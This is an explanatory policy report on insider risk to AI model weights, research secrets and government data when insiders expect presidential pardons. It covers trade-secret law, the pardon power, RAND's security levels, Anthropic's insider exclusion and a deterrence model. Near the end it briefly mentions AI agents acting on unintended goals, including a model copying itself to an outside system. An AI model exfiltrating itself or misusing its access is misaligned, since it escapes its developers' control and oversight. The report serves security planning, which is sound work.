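# Insider risk to AI systems and sensitive data when insiders do not fear prosecution

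## Insiders, what they can take, and what a pardon covers

Insider risk is the danger that someone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, data or premises, through a job or contract, will use it to harm the organisation. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) face this risk because their most valuable property is digital and many employees have to work with it. Government agencies face it because they hold records on almost everyone in the country, some of which feed AI systems. Organisations restrain insiders partly through technical controls and partly through legal deterrence, the fear of criminal punishment. In the United States, a president can cancel that punishment with a pardon, and prosecutors can choose not to seek it. An insider who expects such help can be said to have political protection, and the organisation must then rely on its other restraints.

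### Insiders and their conduct

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises companies and public bodies on security, defines an insider in *Insider Threat Mitigation* as anyone who "has or had" authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. This includes former staff. An engineer who resigned last month may still have files at home or a working password, and certainly remembers how the systems fit together. CISA updated its guide to insider threats in 2026, and Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) lists AI, remote work and involuntary separations among the additions.

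A pardon matters mainly for insider theft and sabotage, because people who cause harm without noticing the risk are not weighing a prison sentence against it. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* covers malicious, complacent and unintentional acts. *Malicious Insider Threats*, a research summary hosted by the University of Nebraska Omaha, divides malicious threats into sabotage, theft of intellectual property, fraud, espionage and targeted violence. At an AI company, theft usually means copying files for a rival, a foreign government or the insider's own start-up. Sabotage means damaging or altering something, for instance by deleting training data or planting a hidden flaw in a model. An engineer who sends confidential code to a personal account to work on it at the weekend is being careless. According to the Nebraska summary, better training and procedures can prevent honest mistakes, while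 keeping workers more engaged can reduce negligence.

Whistleblowing can look exactly like theft in an access log. A whistleblower also copies internal documents and passes them to someone outside, but does so to report a crime or a danger. Federal trade-secret law (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)) protects a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It does not protect posting the material online or taking it to a new employer.

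### What an insider can take

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and whoever holds a copy can run the model. Most of what the developer spent on computing went into producing them, but a model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up only about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A thief with suitable hardware can also train the copy further and remove the refusals the developer built in.

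Research secrets, which are smaller still, include training methods, the results of failed experiments and design choices that get more from the same hardware. An employee can carry some of them out in memory, where scanners cannot detect them. Training data and user data may contain licensed works, private conversations or medical details. Government records, such as tax files and Social Security data, are more dangerous in one respect, because the people they describe never chose to give them to a company and cannot withdraw them.

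Once someone has copied this material, the owner has no way to find every copy, and may not notice the theft for months because the original is still there. A judge can order a defendant to delete the material, but nobody can prove that there isn't another copy on a server abroad. Punishment therefore protects the material only to the extent that the threat of it deters insiders from taking it. How long the damage lasts depends on what the insider took. Model weights lose value as better models appear, but a date of birth never changes and the Social Security Administration rarely replaces a person's number.

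### The federal offences and their penalties

Trade secret statutes fit the theft of AI secrets most closely. They cover two main offences. According to the Congressional Research Service (2014), prosecutors must show for theft of trade secrets that the thief knew the act would injure the owner to someone else's benefit, but for economic espionage they need to show only an intent to benefit a foreign government or one of its instrumentalities. Copying a secret is enough, even though the original stays where it was. The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* section lists duplicating, photographing, downloading and uploading a secret without authorization among the prohibited acts.

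| Offence | Statute | Longest prison term (first offence) | Largest ordinary fine for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets | 18 U.S.C. 1832 | 10 years | $250,000 |
| Economic espionage | 18 U.S.C. 1831 | 15 years | $5 million |
| Obtaining information by unauthorised computer access | 18 U.S.C. 1030(a)(2) | 1 year, or 5 years if done for financial gain, to further another crime, or for information worth over $5,000 | $100,000, or $250,000 for the five-year version |
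| Wire fraud | 18 U.S.C. 1343 | 20 years | $250,000 |
| Wrongful disclosure of agency records, or obtaining them by false pretences | Privacy Act, 5 U.S.C. 552a(i) | None | $5,000 |

Organisations can face far larger fines. The maximum fine for economic espionage is $10 million or three times the value of the secret, whichever is greater, under a 2013 amendment recorded in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* (2021). In 2016, Congress raised the maximum for the ordinary theft offence to $5 million or a similar multiple, whichever is greater.

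Prosecutors can often charge a defendant accused of stealing trade secrets with computer fraud, wire fraud or transporting stolen property as well, according to the Congressional Research Service (2012). The computer-fraud charge has since become harder to use against insiders. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a case about a Georgia police sergeant who had searched a licence-plate database for money, the Supreme Court held that people do not exceed authorised access by misusing information they were entitled to obtain. The same may apply to an engineer with valid credentials for the system that stores a model's weights, whatever company policy forbids. Prosecutors would then rely mainly on trade-secret law.

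Under the Privacy Act, it is a misdemeanour for federal employees, and employees of certain contractors, to wilfully give identifiable records to someone not entitled to them, or for anyone to obtain such records by deceit. The penalty is a fine with no prison term, whether the file describes one person or the whole population. Unlawfully disclosing tax returns or information held by the Social Security Administration carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors can also try the general statute on theft of government property, which has a maximum of ten years, though courts disagree about whether a copy of information counts as property. Where the Privacy Act is the only charge that fits, a pardon would remove very little criminal punishment.

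### What a pardon reaches

Article II of the Constitution lets the president pardon "Offences against the United States", though a pardon cannot stop or undo an impeachment. The phrase "against the United States" limits the power to federal crimes, and the Heritage Foundation's *Pardon Power* accordingly excludes state and civil cases. For federal crimes, the power has few limits. In the leading case, *Ex parte Garland*, the Supreme Court sided with a former Confederate senator whom President Andrew Johnson had pardoned. In a passage quoted in the National Constitution Center's history of the pardon power, the Court held that Congress can neither limit the effect of a pardon nor exclude any class of offender.

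*Garland* also settled when a president may grant a pardon. The Congressional Research Service (2017) reads the case to mean that the offence must already have happened but that the president need not wait for an indictment. In 1974 Gerald Ford pardoned Richard Nixon, before any indictment, for all federal offences that Nixon "has committed or may have committed" during a stated period. George H. W. Bush pardoned the former defence secretary Caspar Weinberger in 1992, before Weinberger's trial in the Iran-contra affair.

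A president cannot pardon crimes that have not yet been committed. A president who could do so could in effect suspend the law for chosen people. Chan Robles' *Pardons and Reprieves*, a commentary on the constitutional text, traces the objection to James II of England, who lost the throne largely for claiming such a power. An insider considering copying a model's weights next month therefore cannot already have a valid pardon for it. At most the insider has a promise, which no court will enforce, and the president may change their mind or leave office before keeping it. Even an announced pardon can be withdrawn before it is delivered. In December 2008, George W. Bush granted a pardon to Isaac Toussie, a New York property developer, and withdrew it the next day, before anyone had delivered it.

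State prosecution is the main criminal risk that remains. In *Gamble v. United States* (2019), the Supreme Court reaffirmed that a state and the federal government are separate sovereigns, so each may prosecute the same conduct without violating the constitutional ban on double jeopardy. California, where several of the largest AI companies are based, makes it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, to knowingly access a computer system and copy its data without permission.

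The pardon of Tina Peters tested this limit in a case about copied data. Peters was the clerk of Mesa County, Colorado. In 2024, a state jury convicted her over a scheme that let an outsider copy the hard drives of the county's voting system, and a judge sentenced her to nine years in prison. She denied wrongdoing. President Donald Trump pardoned her on December 5, 2025. The Justice Department's *Clemency Grants by President Donald J. Trump (2025-Present)* lists the pardon as covering offences that Peters "has or may have committed" in connection with election security in 2020 and 2021. The pardon did not free her from state prison, because her convictions were under Colorado law.

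Although *Gamble* permits a second prosecution, some states forbid it by statute. New York courts threw out state fraud charges against Paul Manafort, Trump's former campaign chairman, because a federal jury had already tried him for overlapping conduct. A New York law of October 2019 narrows that protection for people with close ties to a president who pardons them. California gives a defence to anyone whom a federal court has already convicted or acquitted of the same act. Somewhat perversely, a California prosecutor is therefore free to act if the pardon comes before any federal trial, but may not be if it follows a federal conviction.

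### Restitution, paid and unpaid

A criminal court can order a thief to repay the victim, and a pardon's effect on that money depends on where it is. In *Knote v. United States* (1877), the Supreme Court held that a pardon does not restore property that has passed to others as a result of the conviction. Judge Randolph Moss relied on *Knote* when Hector Vargas Santos, who was convicted over the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol, asked for a refund after Trump's mass pardon. Law&Crime reported that Moss wrote that the law presumes penalties imposed after a conviction were "rightfully done and justly suffered".

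A pardoned defendant may be able to recover money paid because of a conviction if an appeal was still pending at the time of the pardon. Judge James Boasberg at first refused refunds to a couple, Ballenger and Price. In a later ruling, covered by California Insider, he still held that the pardon alone gave them no right to the money. But the pardon had made their appeals moot, so the appeals court had vacated their convictions, and the government no longer had a conviction to justify keeping the payments. Other judges in the same court had disagreed, and Law&Crime reported Boasberg's view that they had wrongly treated the pardon itself as the deciding factor. Judge John Bates had already ordered the first such refund, $2,270 to Yvonne St Cyr, with evident reluctance, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Prosecutors sided with defendants whose appeals were pending, and CNN (2026)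 reported that the federal appeals court in Washington was considering the issue.

Victims stand to lose most through unpaid restitution, because a full pardon generally ends the duty to pay what remains due under the criminal judgment. The official list includes Devon Archer, a securities-fraud defendant pardoned in March 2025, who owed $43.4 million in restitution when sentenced. The list does not show how much each person had already paid. House Judiciary Democrats (2026) put the total loss to victims from Trump's clemency at nearly $1.7 billion. This partisan estimate includes fines as well as restitution, although federal fines go to the government and not directly to the person harmed. A pardon could wipe out a restitution order in an AI company's favour and leave the company to bring its own lawsuit.

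### Protection without a pardon

Officials can protect an insider without granting clemency, most simply by declining to prosecute, a decision that courts almost never review. But that protection lasts only while those officials are in office. The limitation period for most federal crimes is five years, so a theft committed in December 2026 could still lead to charges in late 2031, almost three years after the present presidential term ends. Without a pardon before the term ends, the insider would remain at risk of federal charges until the limitation period expired.

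Government insiders have a further defence that employees of private companies generally lack. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a state cannot punish a federal officer for an act that federal law authorised and that the officer reasonably thought necessary to the job. The doctrine dates from *In re Neagle* (1890), in which the Supreme Court freed a deputy marshal whom California had charged with murder for shooting a man while guarding a justice. It would be hard to argue that the defence covers copying an agency's database for private use. A person who can point to a superior's order has a better argument, and can ask to move the case to federal court.

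Weakened oversight matters earlier, because it lowers the chance that anyone discovers the act. Inspectors general investigate misconduct inside federal agencies, and Congress requires a president to give notice and reasons before removing one. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. A federal judge later found the removals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. Ronald Reagan also dismissed the sitting inspectors general when he took office in 1981, before Congress tightened the law. An agency without an independent investigator may still keep perfect access logs, but it may have nobody with both the authority and the will to act on them.

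Officials also decide which charges an existing pardon covers. In February 2025 the Justice Department interpreted the January 6 pardons to cover separate gun charges arising from searches during the investigation, as reported in Michigan Public's *Justice Department broadens Jan. 6 pardons to cover gun, drug-related charges* (2025).

### The clemency record to December 2026

Expectations of a pardon come from what presidents have done and what they say they will do. On December 3, 2026, Trump signed 63 pardons and commutations (a commutation shortens a sentence but leaves the conviction in place). AP's *President Trump signs more pardons and commutations* (2026) compares the totals, using Justice Department records for the second term. The department's own *Past Clemency Action and Statistics (2009-2025)* appears to count only people who applied through its Office of the Pardon Attorney,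 the ordinary route.

| President | Pardons (AP) | Pardons to applicants through the ordinary route (Justice Department) |
|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush | 189 | Outside the period |
| Barack Obama | 212 | 208 |
| Donald Trump, first term | 144 | 60 |
| Joe Biden | About 80 | 66 |
| Donald Trump, second term | About 220 before December 3, 2026, besides the January 6 pardons | Outside the period |

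Biden, however, granted 4,165 commutations, many of them to non-violent drug offenders, while Trump has granted about 130 over both terms. The pardon totals in Ballotpedia (2025) leave out people not named individually in Trump's two mass pardons of 2025. The first, on January 20, freed or cleared more than 1,500 people charged over the Capitol attack. The second, in November, covered conduct in support of alternative slates of presidential electors in 2020.

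An ordinary applicant, such as an unknown engineer, has poor odds. Biden granted 6% of the applications the Justice Department received during his presidency, Obama granted 5%, and Trump granted 1% in his first term, which ended with most applications still undecided. In 2025 some 16,145 people applied, according to Law360, which also found consultants asking more than $1 million to help with a petition. The gap between 60 and 144 in Trump's first term suggests a second route for people who can reach the president or whose cause he shares. An insider with such connections could reasonably expect better odds.

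Both recent presidents have used pardons to protect people close to them. Biden pardoned his son Hunter in December 2024. In the last minutes of his term, he issued pre-emptive pardons to five other relatives, citing "unrelenting attacks and threats" against his family, according to WOND Radio's *Trump says he would consider pardoning administration members* (2026). He also issued pre-emptive pardons to the public-health official Anthony Fauci, General Mark Milley and the members of Congress who had investigated the Capitol attack. The Trump administration later opened a review of pardons that Biden reportedly signed by autopen, a signing machine, according to Executive Functions' *Pardons and Clemency*, so even someone who has already been pardoned may face some uncertainty.

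Trump has cited Biden's example in discussing pardons for current staff. Asked by *TIME* about pardoning members of the administration, he said, "Yeah, sure, I'd do that," according to ABC News' *Trump says he would consider pardoning administration members* (2026). Later in October, Radcliffe (2026), in *Trump Renews Talks of Pardoning White House Staff*, relayed a press report that White House lawyers were studying pre-emptive pardons for junior officials, possibly by policy area. The White House had not confirmed the report, and Trump said the idea had not had serious thought. By November he was firmer, telling CBS News that he intended to issue "tremendous numbers of pardons" before leaving office, as summarised in IANS's *Trump plans sweeping pardons before exit* (2026). These statements concern people who serve the administration, so they bear most directly on insiders in government.

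Presidents of both parties have granted clemency before to people who took or mishandled protected information. On his last day in office in 2001, Bill Clinton pardoned John Deutch, a former CIA director who had kept classified files on home computers, and Samuel Loring Morison, a naval analyst convicted of giving satellite photographs to a magazine. Obama commuted the sentence of Chelsea Manning, the Army analyst who sent military and diplomatic files to WikiLeaks. Trump pardoned Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had admitted stealing a trade secret from Google. Of the four, only Deutch was never sentenced, and Manning spent about seven years in custody. Nothing on the public record suggests that any of them expected clemency when they acted.

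In late November 2026, Trump said that a pardon for Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, was "always an option", though probably unnecessary. The remark followed concerns that industry secrets might have reached a suspected Chinese spy through a reported personal relationship. *Trump Floats Jensen Huang Pardon as DOJ Insists There's No Investigation* (Gooding, 2026) also quoted Attorney General Todd Blanche, who said there was no suspected wrongdoing.

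## What AI security plans assume about insiders

A pardon weakens an AI company's security only to the extent that the company relied on the threat of punishment to restrain its staff. Published plans differ in how much they rely on that threat. RAND, an American research organisation, suggests warning staff that their employer will prosecute tampering (RAND 2024). Anthropic and Google DeepMind both draw on RAND's security levels. Anthropic's security standard has no such warning, but it does not cover the insiders with the best access. European and Californian rules mention insiders but leave most of the detail to the companies.

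### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, two of whom specialised in insider threats. It sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they could put into one operation, and listed the measures that would probably stop each class. Each class has a matching security level, and a company at level 3 should also have every measure in levels 1 and 2.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of one operation | Position of insiders |
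|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | The company trusts staff to keep sensitive data on its own systems |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Outside the threat model |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money and skill but much more access | Inside the threat model |
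| 4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | As level 3, with stricter vetting |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | As level 4, and nobody works on the system alone |

A company at level 2 may have excellent defences against outsiders but very little protection against its own engineers. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

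Level 3 mainly aims to reduce the number of people who can take anything. RAND suggests that at most 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights, through an interface that limits how much data comes out. Up to 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 could make copies. Each full copy would need approval from several people, including a senior executive. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

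The other level 3 measures concern staff. The company checks the background of every employee and screens those with sensitive access again every six months. It also gives outside testers an employee's credentials and asks them to try to steal the weights. Level 4 adds a programme modelled on the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US military uses to assess people who handle nuclear weapons. In 2024, RAND judged level 5 unachievable.

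### Where RAND relies on punishment

Two of RAND's level 3 measures explicitly rely on fear of punishment. Under the first, staff should know that the company monitors their interactions with the model weights, "to create deterrence among nonaligned employees". Under the second, the company may tell staff that it will "aggressively prosecute" any tampering with sensitive files, whether deliberate or negligent, and ask them to sign a statement about the consequences. A company can sue or report the theft, but it must leave any prosecution to officials.

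Legal deterrence probably also affects RAND's ratings of how feasible each attack is. The experts scored 38 ways of stealing weights from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, considering both whether the attack would work and whether the attacker would accept its costs and risks. RAND then generally placed each defence at the lowest level where the matching attack scored above 1. If attackers stopped fearing prison, some scores should rise, and some defences now at level 4 might belong at level 3, though the published scores do not show how many. But each score describes the most capable attacker in its class, which at level 3 will often be a criminal gang, so bolder insiders might have little effect on the scores.

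RAND's attacker classes have no obvious place for an insider with political protection. RAND lists "legal cover" as a resource of state-backed attackers at levels 4 and 5, but not of insiders at level 3. Someone who expects a pardon would combine an employee's access with a weaker, domestic version of that cover. RAND comes closest to addressing this problem when it cautions that most of its analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign government. It warns that companies will find security much harder where intelligence services have a history of using state power within their own country.

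The same difficulty affects reporting. At level 4, RAND recommends that employees have somewhere outside the company to report suspected illegitimate access, such as the FBI if a senior company official is involved. This is sensible when the FBI is free to investigate, but employees may need somewhere else to report if the official has friends in government.

### Research secrets

Limits on copying protect research secrets less well than they protect weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's levels to what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. They drew on a workshop and follow-up work with 20 experts. The stakes are considerable because, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance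 about every eight months.

An insight may exist in code, in a slide deck and in the heads of thirty researchers at once. Someone can give it away in a short conversation, and some of the most important insights are the easiest to explain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain insights without authorisation, including elicitation (drawing information out of someone in apparently innocent conversation). Former employees are another route, which the experts thought even amateurs could exploit. A thief needs computing power and skilled engineers to use a stolen training method, but can sell it to someone who has both.

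The plans rely mainly on compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people know the whole of anything. At level 3, they combine this with formal data classification and an insider-threat programme. Level 4 may require isolated facilities and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. These measures are a heavy burden on a research organisation, whose staff make progress partly by talking to one another.

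Legal deterrence therefore matters more for research secrets than for weights. Once an engineer who knows a training method leaves, only loyalty, contracts and the law restrain them from sharing it. However, fear of prosecution does not stop people from accidentally saying too much at a conference, and the experts considered careless disclosure a major risk.

### Anthropic's exclusion of insiders with access

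Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applies stronger safeguards to more capable models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) includes a security standard for the third tier of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The standard requires the company to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal model weights, including attempts by criminal hackers, corporate espionage teams and its own employees. In a footnote, Anthropic commits to controlling "basic" insider risk but treats "sophisticated" and state-compromised insiders as out of scope.

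"Basic" and "sophisticated" here describe an insider's access rather than skill. A basic insider has no permanent or temporary access to systems that process the weights, while a sophisticated insider has such access or can request it. A junior engineer who may ask for an hour's access is therefore sophisticated, and a gifted hacker in the sales department is basic. The commitment does not cover sophisticated insiders, who are the people best placed to copy the weights.

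The wording took effect on May 14, 2025. Anthropic (2026) calls it a "minor revision" in its public log of policy changes, though the previous text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That same month, Anthropic applied ASL-3 to a model for the first time. Anthropic gives no reason in the footnote for leaving these insiders out. It argues that the model would not add much to the harm that the excluded state programmes can already do. This argument is less convincing for a lone employee, who could sell the weights to a group that the model would help a great deal.

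Anthropic does have controls on the people it excludes. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes two-party authorisation for any employee who needs access to the weights, with permission that expires automatically. It also describes egress limits and company devices that run only approved software. None of these controls depends on the employee's fear of prison. But Anthropic called its egress limits preliminary at the time, and was still working to reduce exceptions and bypasses to its controls. Under the footnote, Anthropic did not promise that these measures would be enough against an employee with access.

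The exclusion also led to an argument about who counts as an insider. Claude runs in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In late 2025 a critic alleged that an espionage team at one of those companies, with an executive's backing, could extract the weights from the company's own servers. The critic took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's staff, and so argued that the exclusion did not cover a supplier's employees and that Anthropic was violating its policy. Anthropic's deputy security chief replied that ASL-3 protections apply in all its deployment environments, including cloud providers. Another employee said that the scenario was out of scope and defended a broader meaning of "insider", close to CISA's, which is based on authorised access rather than employer. That employee had taken "sophisticated" to mean people authorised to access the weights themselves, and could not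 explain why the footnote refers to systems that process them.

Nobody has settled the dispute in public. Part of it was technical. Defenders of the cloud companies argued that the companies' hardware prevents even their own operators from reading customers' data, and the critic doubted that the hardware would withstand unlimited physical access. Another objection was that no executive would approve the theft, because it would be a felony that could lead to prison. That objection relies on legal deterrence instead of a technical control, so it would be weaker if the executive had reason to expect a pardon.

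Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 introduced roadmaps with detailed safety goals, and reports that quantify the risk from all deployed models. In April the company reported that it had launched the "moonshot" research projects planned in its roadmap. The logged changes up to version 3.3, which took effect on May 26, 2026, do not mention insiders.

### Other company and legal frameworks

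Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) uses RAND's security levels. It recommends level 2 for models that could give serious help with chemical or biological weapons or with cyberattacks, and reserves levels 3 and 4 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Because RAND leaves insiders out of level 2, a company could meet the recommendation for a model useful to weapon-makers while doing little about its own staff. The recommendation is a minimum, and Google may well do more. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) describes its security controls in more general terms. They include giving staff only the access their jobs require and monitoring logs continuously.

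The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more explicit about insiders. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to specify which attackers their security should withstand, and these must include insiders. Its recommended measures include background checks on employees and contractors who could gain access to unreleased model weights, and training in recognising and reporting insider threats. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

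California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, which must describe how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties". The law does not prescribe particular controls, so a developer could comply by publishing and following a fairly weak plan. If a developer breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A presidential pardon cannot cancel that penalty. Because the company pays it rather than the thief, the company has a reason to install controls regardless of what federal prosecutors do.

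Neither the European code nor the Californian law lists the threat of prosecution among its safeguards. Google DeepMind includes RAND's warnings to staff only by reference, when it recommends RAND's security level 3 or above.

### Vetting and clearances

Employers have more reason to be careful about whom they trust if theft may go unpunished. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put vetting to government standards at level 4 of their 2026 framework, and note that some measures at that level might need the government's help. They say protection against a state-backed attacker would probably require such vetting, but they do not recommend that every company adopt it. RAND had already suggested vetting investors as well, since an investor can press a company into giving someone access.

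A company can check references and criminal records by itself, but only the government can grant a security clearance. An agency can refuse or revoke a clearance without a criminal conviction, which makes clearances useful against insiders who do not fear prosecution. But a president willing to pardon an insider could probably also get that insider cleared. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court traced control over access to national-security information to the president's constitutional powers. On January 20, 2025, Trump cited a backlog and ordered immediate interim clearances, lasting up to six months, for White House staff whose checks were unfinished. An AI company that relied on government vetting would do well to keep its own right to refuse access.

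### Which measures depend on punishment

The table sorts the main measures by how they work. Several do more than one job, and the third column gives the main one.

| Measure | Source | Main type | Effect if punishment is unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-party authorisation | RAND; Anthropic | Preventive | Keeps its value unless the second person colludes or gives in to pressure |
| Caps on how many people have access | RAND | Preventive | Keeps its value |
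| Egress limits | RAND; Anthropic | Preventive | Keep their value for large files |
| Approved-software lists | RAND; Anthropic | Preventive | Keep their value |
| Compartmentalisation | Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | Preventive | Keeps its value, but people still remember what they know |
| Background checks and repeated screening | RAND; EU code | Preventive | Keep some value, if the employer can act on the result |
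| Access logs and automatic alerts | RAND; Anthropic | Detective | Keep their value only if someone can act on them |
| Honeypots (decoys such as fake weights) | RAND; Anthropic | Detective | As for logs |
| Reports from colleagues | RAND; EU code | Detective | Lose value if staff think nobody will act |
| Telling staff that the company monitors them | RAND | Deterrent | Loses much of its value |
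| Warnings of prosecution | RAND | Deterrent | Lose most of their value |

The value of a detective control depends on its timing. An alert that lets a guard cut the connection halfway through a transfer protects the weights even if the insider does not fear prosecution. If the company discovers the transfer in a log a month later, it can only dismiss the employee, sue or call the police. A pardon would not prevent dismissal or a lawsuit, so even measures that rely on deterrence would still have some effect.

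Reports from colleagues could give more warning. In almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, according to a US Defense Department report cited by RAND. The figure covers only convictions, so it may not hold for undiscovered or unprosecuted thefts. An employee who expects the authorities to protect the suspect may also decide that reporting is not worth the trouble.

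The deterrent measures do not work directly on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. An agent that writes code inside an AI company may hold credentials much like an employee's, but no court can imprison it. Prosecutors could charge a person who told it to steal, though there may be no such person if the agent acted on a goal its developers never intended. The EU code already counts theft or sabotage by a model, including a model copying itself to an outside system, as a form of insider threat. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a more ordinary danger, in which a coding assistant with wide access shows an employee material from a project the employee has no permission to see. A company can retrain an agent or confine it to a sealed environment, which it could not do to an employee. But because controls on agents cannot rely on fear of prison, strong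 ones will also give the company some protection against people who do not fear prosecution.

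## The theory of deterrence when a pardon is expected

The standard economic model of crime compares what an insider could gain with what they could expect to lose. It gives a rough estimate of how much security an organisation loses when an insider expects a pardon. A pardon removes only part of the expected loss, so the estimate depends heavily on the consequences that remain, such as dismissal and a lawsuit.

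### Becker's model

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) treats breaking the law as an ordinary economic choice. People offend if they expect to gain more than they would by spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view, offenders want much the same things as everyone else but face different costs and benefits.

Becker wrote the expected utility of an offence as pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y). Y is the income from the offence, including any psychological reward, f is the punishment expressed in money, and p is the chance of conviction. U measures how much the person values each level of income. For someone indifferent to risk, who cares only about the average result, the expression simplifies to Y − pf. Such a person expects to benefit from the offence if Y is larger than the expected penalty, pf.

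Becker measured the cost of a prison sentence as the earnings a prisoner loses plus the value they place on their lost freedom and comforts. The same sentence therefore costs a highly paid AI researcher more than someone with poor job prospects.

### Adding the chance of a pardon

Suppose that a convicted insider has a chance q of receiving a pardon. The chance of suffering the punishment falls from p to p(1 − q). Other costs remain: state charges, lawsuits, dismissal and, as Janai Nelson of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund noted in a post reported by Radcliffe, professional sanctions. Most of these costs follow from discovery, whether or not a court convicts anyone, so they need a probability of their own. Leaving state prosecution aside, the insider has enough to lose when:

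G < p(1 − q)S + dC

The last column of the table gives invented figures for an engineer who could sell a copy of a model's weights to a rival.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| G | Gain from the offence | $2 million |
| p | Chance of conviction | 0.3 |
| q | Chance of a pardon after conviction | Varies |
| S | Cost of the punishment to the offender | $10 million |
| d | Chance that someone finds out | 0.4 |
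| C | Costs a pardon leaves: job, reputation, civil damages | Varies |

The criminology paper *Deterrence, Criminal Opportunities, and Police* (Nagin, Solow and Lum, 2015) uses a similar rule, in which an offender acts only if the expected profit exceeds some minimum. That minimum is higher for people with good lawful alternatives, but the formula above sets it at zero. Most AI engineers could earn a great deal honestly, so the formula probably makes them look easier to tempt than they are.

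### What the example shows

Without a pardon, the engineer's expected penalty is 0.3 × $10 million, or $3 million, which is more than the gain. Each increase of ten percentage points in q reduces the expected penalty by $300,000. If the engineer has nothing else to lose, so that C is zero, deterrence fails once q exceeds one third.

Suppose discovery would also cost the engineer $2 million in lost pay, reputation and damages (C). With a 40% chance of discovery, this adds $800,000 to the expected loss, which a pardon cannot remove. Deterrence then fails only once q passes 0.6. If a pardon is certain, only dC remains, and C must reach $5 million to match the gain.

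| Costs a pardon leaves (C) | Their expected value (dC) | Deterrence fails once q passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | One third |
| $2 million | $0.8 million | 0.6 |
| $4 million | $1.6 million | 0.87 |
| $5 million | $2 million | 1 (a certain pardon) |

By the same arithmetic, with C at $2 million, an insider who could gain less than $800,000 would hold back even if sure of a pardon, and one who could gain more than $3.8 million would go ahead even with no hope of one. Expecting a pardon changes behaviour only when the possible gain is between those figures. Where a real insider falls depends on quantities that nobody has measured well.

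For an ordinary applicant, q is also small. With a 5% chance of a pardon, the expected penalty in the example would fall only from $3 million to $2.85 million. The problem therefore mainly concerns insiders who have connections or whose offence serves a cause the president favours.

Longer sentences are a poor remedy. Becker discusses Jeremy Bentham's dictum that less certain punishments should be more severe. In the example with C at zero, a 50% chance of a pardon would require a punishment that the offender considers as bad as losing more than $13.3 million, and a 90% chance would raise that figure to almost $67 million. If a pardon is certain, no sentence is long enough, because the pardon would cancel it. Becker also notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very harsh, which would lower p.

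An AI company can raise the chance of discovery or make weights harder to sell, but it has no control over q. *The Economics of Presidential Pardons and Commutations* (Landes and Posner, 2009) models the supply of pardons as depending on what the president stands to gain or lose politically. Legislators might change the limits on the pardon power. *Reforming the Presidential Pardon Power* (Whitehead, 2026) urges Congress to prevent corrupt pardons while promoting mercy in deserving cases. A constitutional amendment to restrict the power is before the House, but the political scientist Calvin Jillson told Newsweek that it had "virtually no chance" of passing.

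### Certainty, severity and speed

The idea that certainty matters more than severity is much older than Becker's model. Cesare Beccaria argued in *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764) that a small but certain punishment makes a stronger impression than a severe one that people hope to escape. He objected to pardons for this reason, writing that they nourish "the flattering hope of impunity". A review published by NSI (2024), a US research company, ranks the likelihood of punishment as most important for deterrence, followed by its speed and then its severity. It adds that people's estimates of risk often, but not always, affect how much they break rules.

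In the simplified formula, certainty and severity count equally, since halving p has the same effect as halving S. Becker showed that their relative weight depends on a person's attitude to risk. People who enjoy risk respond more to certainty, while those who dislike it respond more to severity. From data on seven felonies, including robbery and car theft, Becker inferred that offenders on the whole liked risk. A salaried engineer with a mortgage may well dislike it and dread even a small chance of prison. Such a person would act only if q rose above the thresholds in the example.

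Nagin, in *Deterrence*, narrows the principle further, arguing that the certainty of apprehension deters people, rather than the severity of what follows. Evidence from ordinary crime cannot show how well apprehension deters when no punishment follows, because a person who gets caught normally faces at least some risk of punishment. The principle therefore does not establish that pardons hardly matter, even though they do not change an offender's chance of getting caught.

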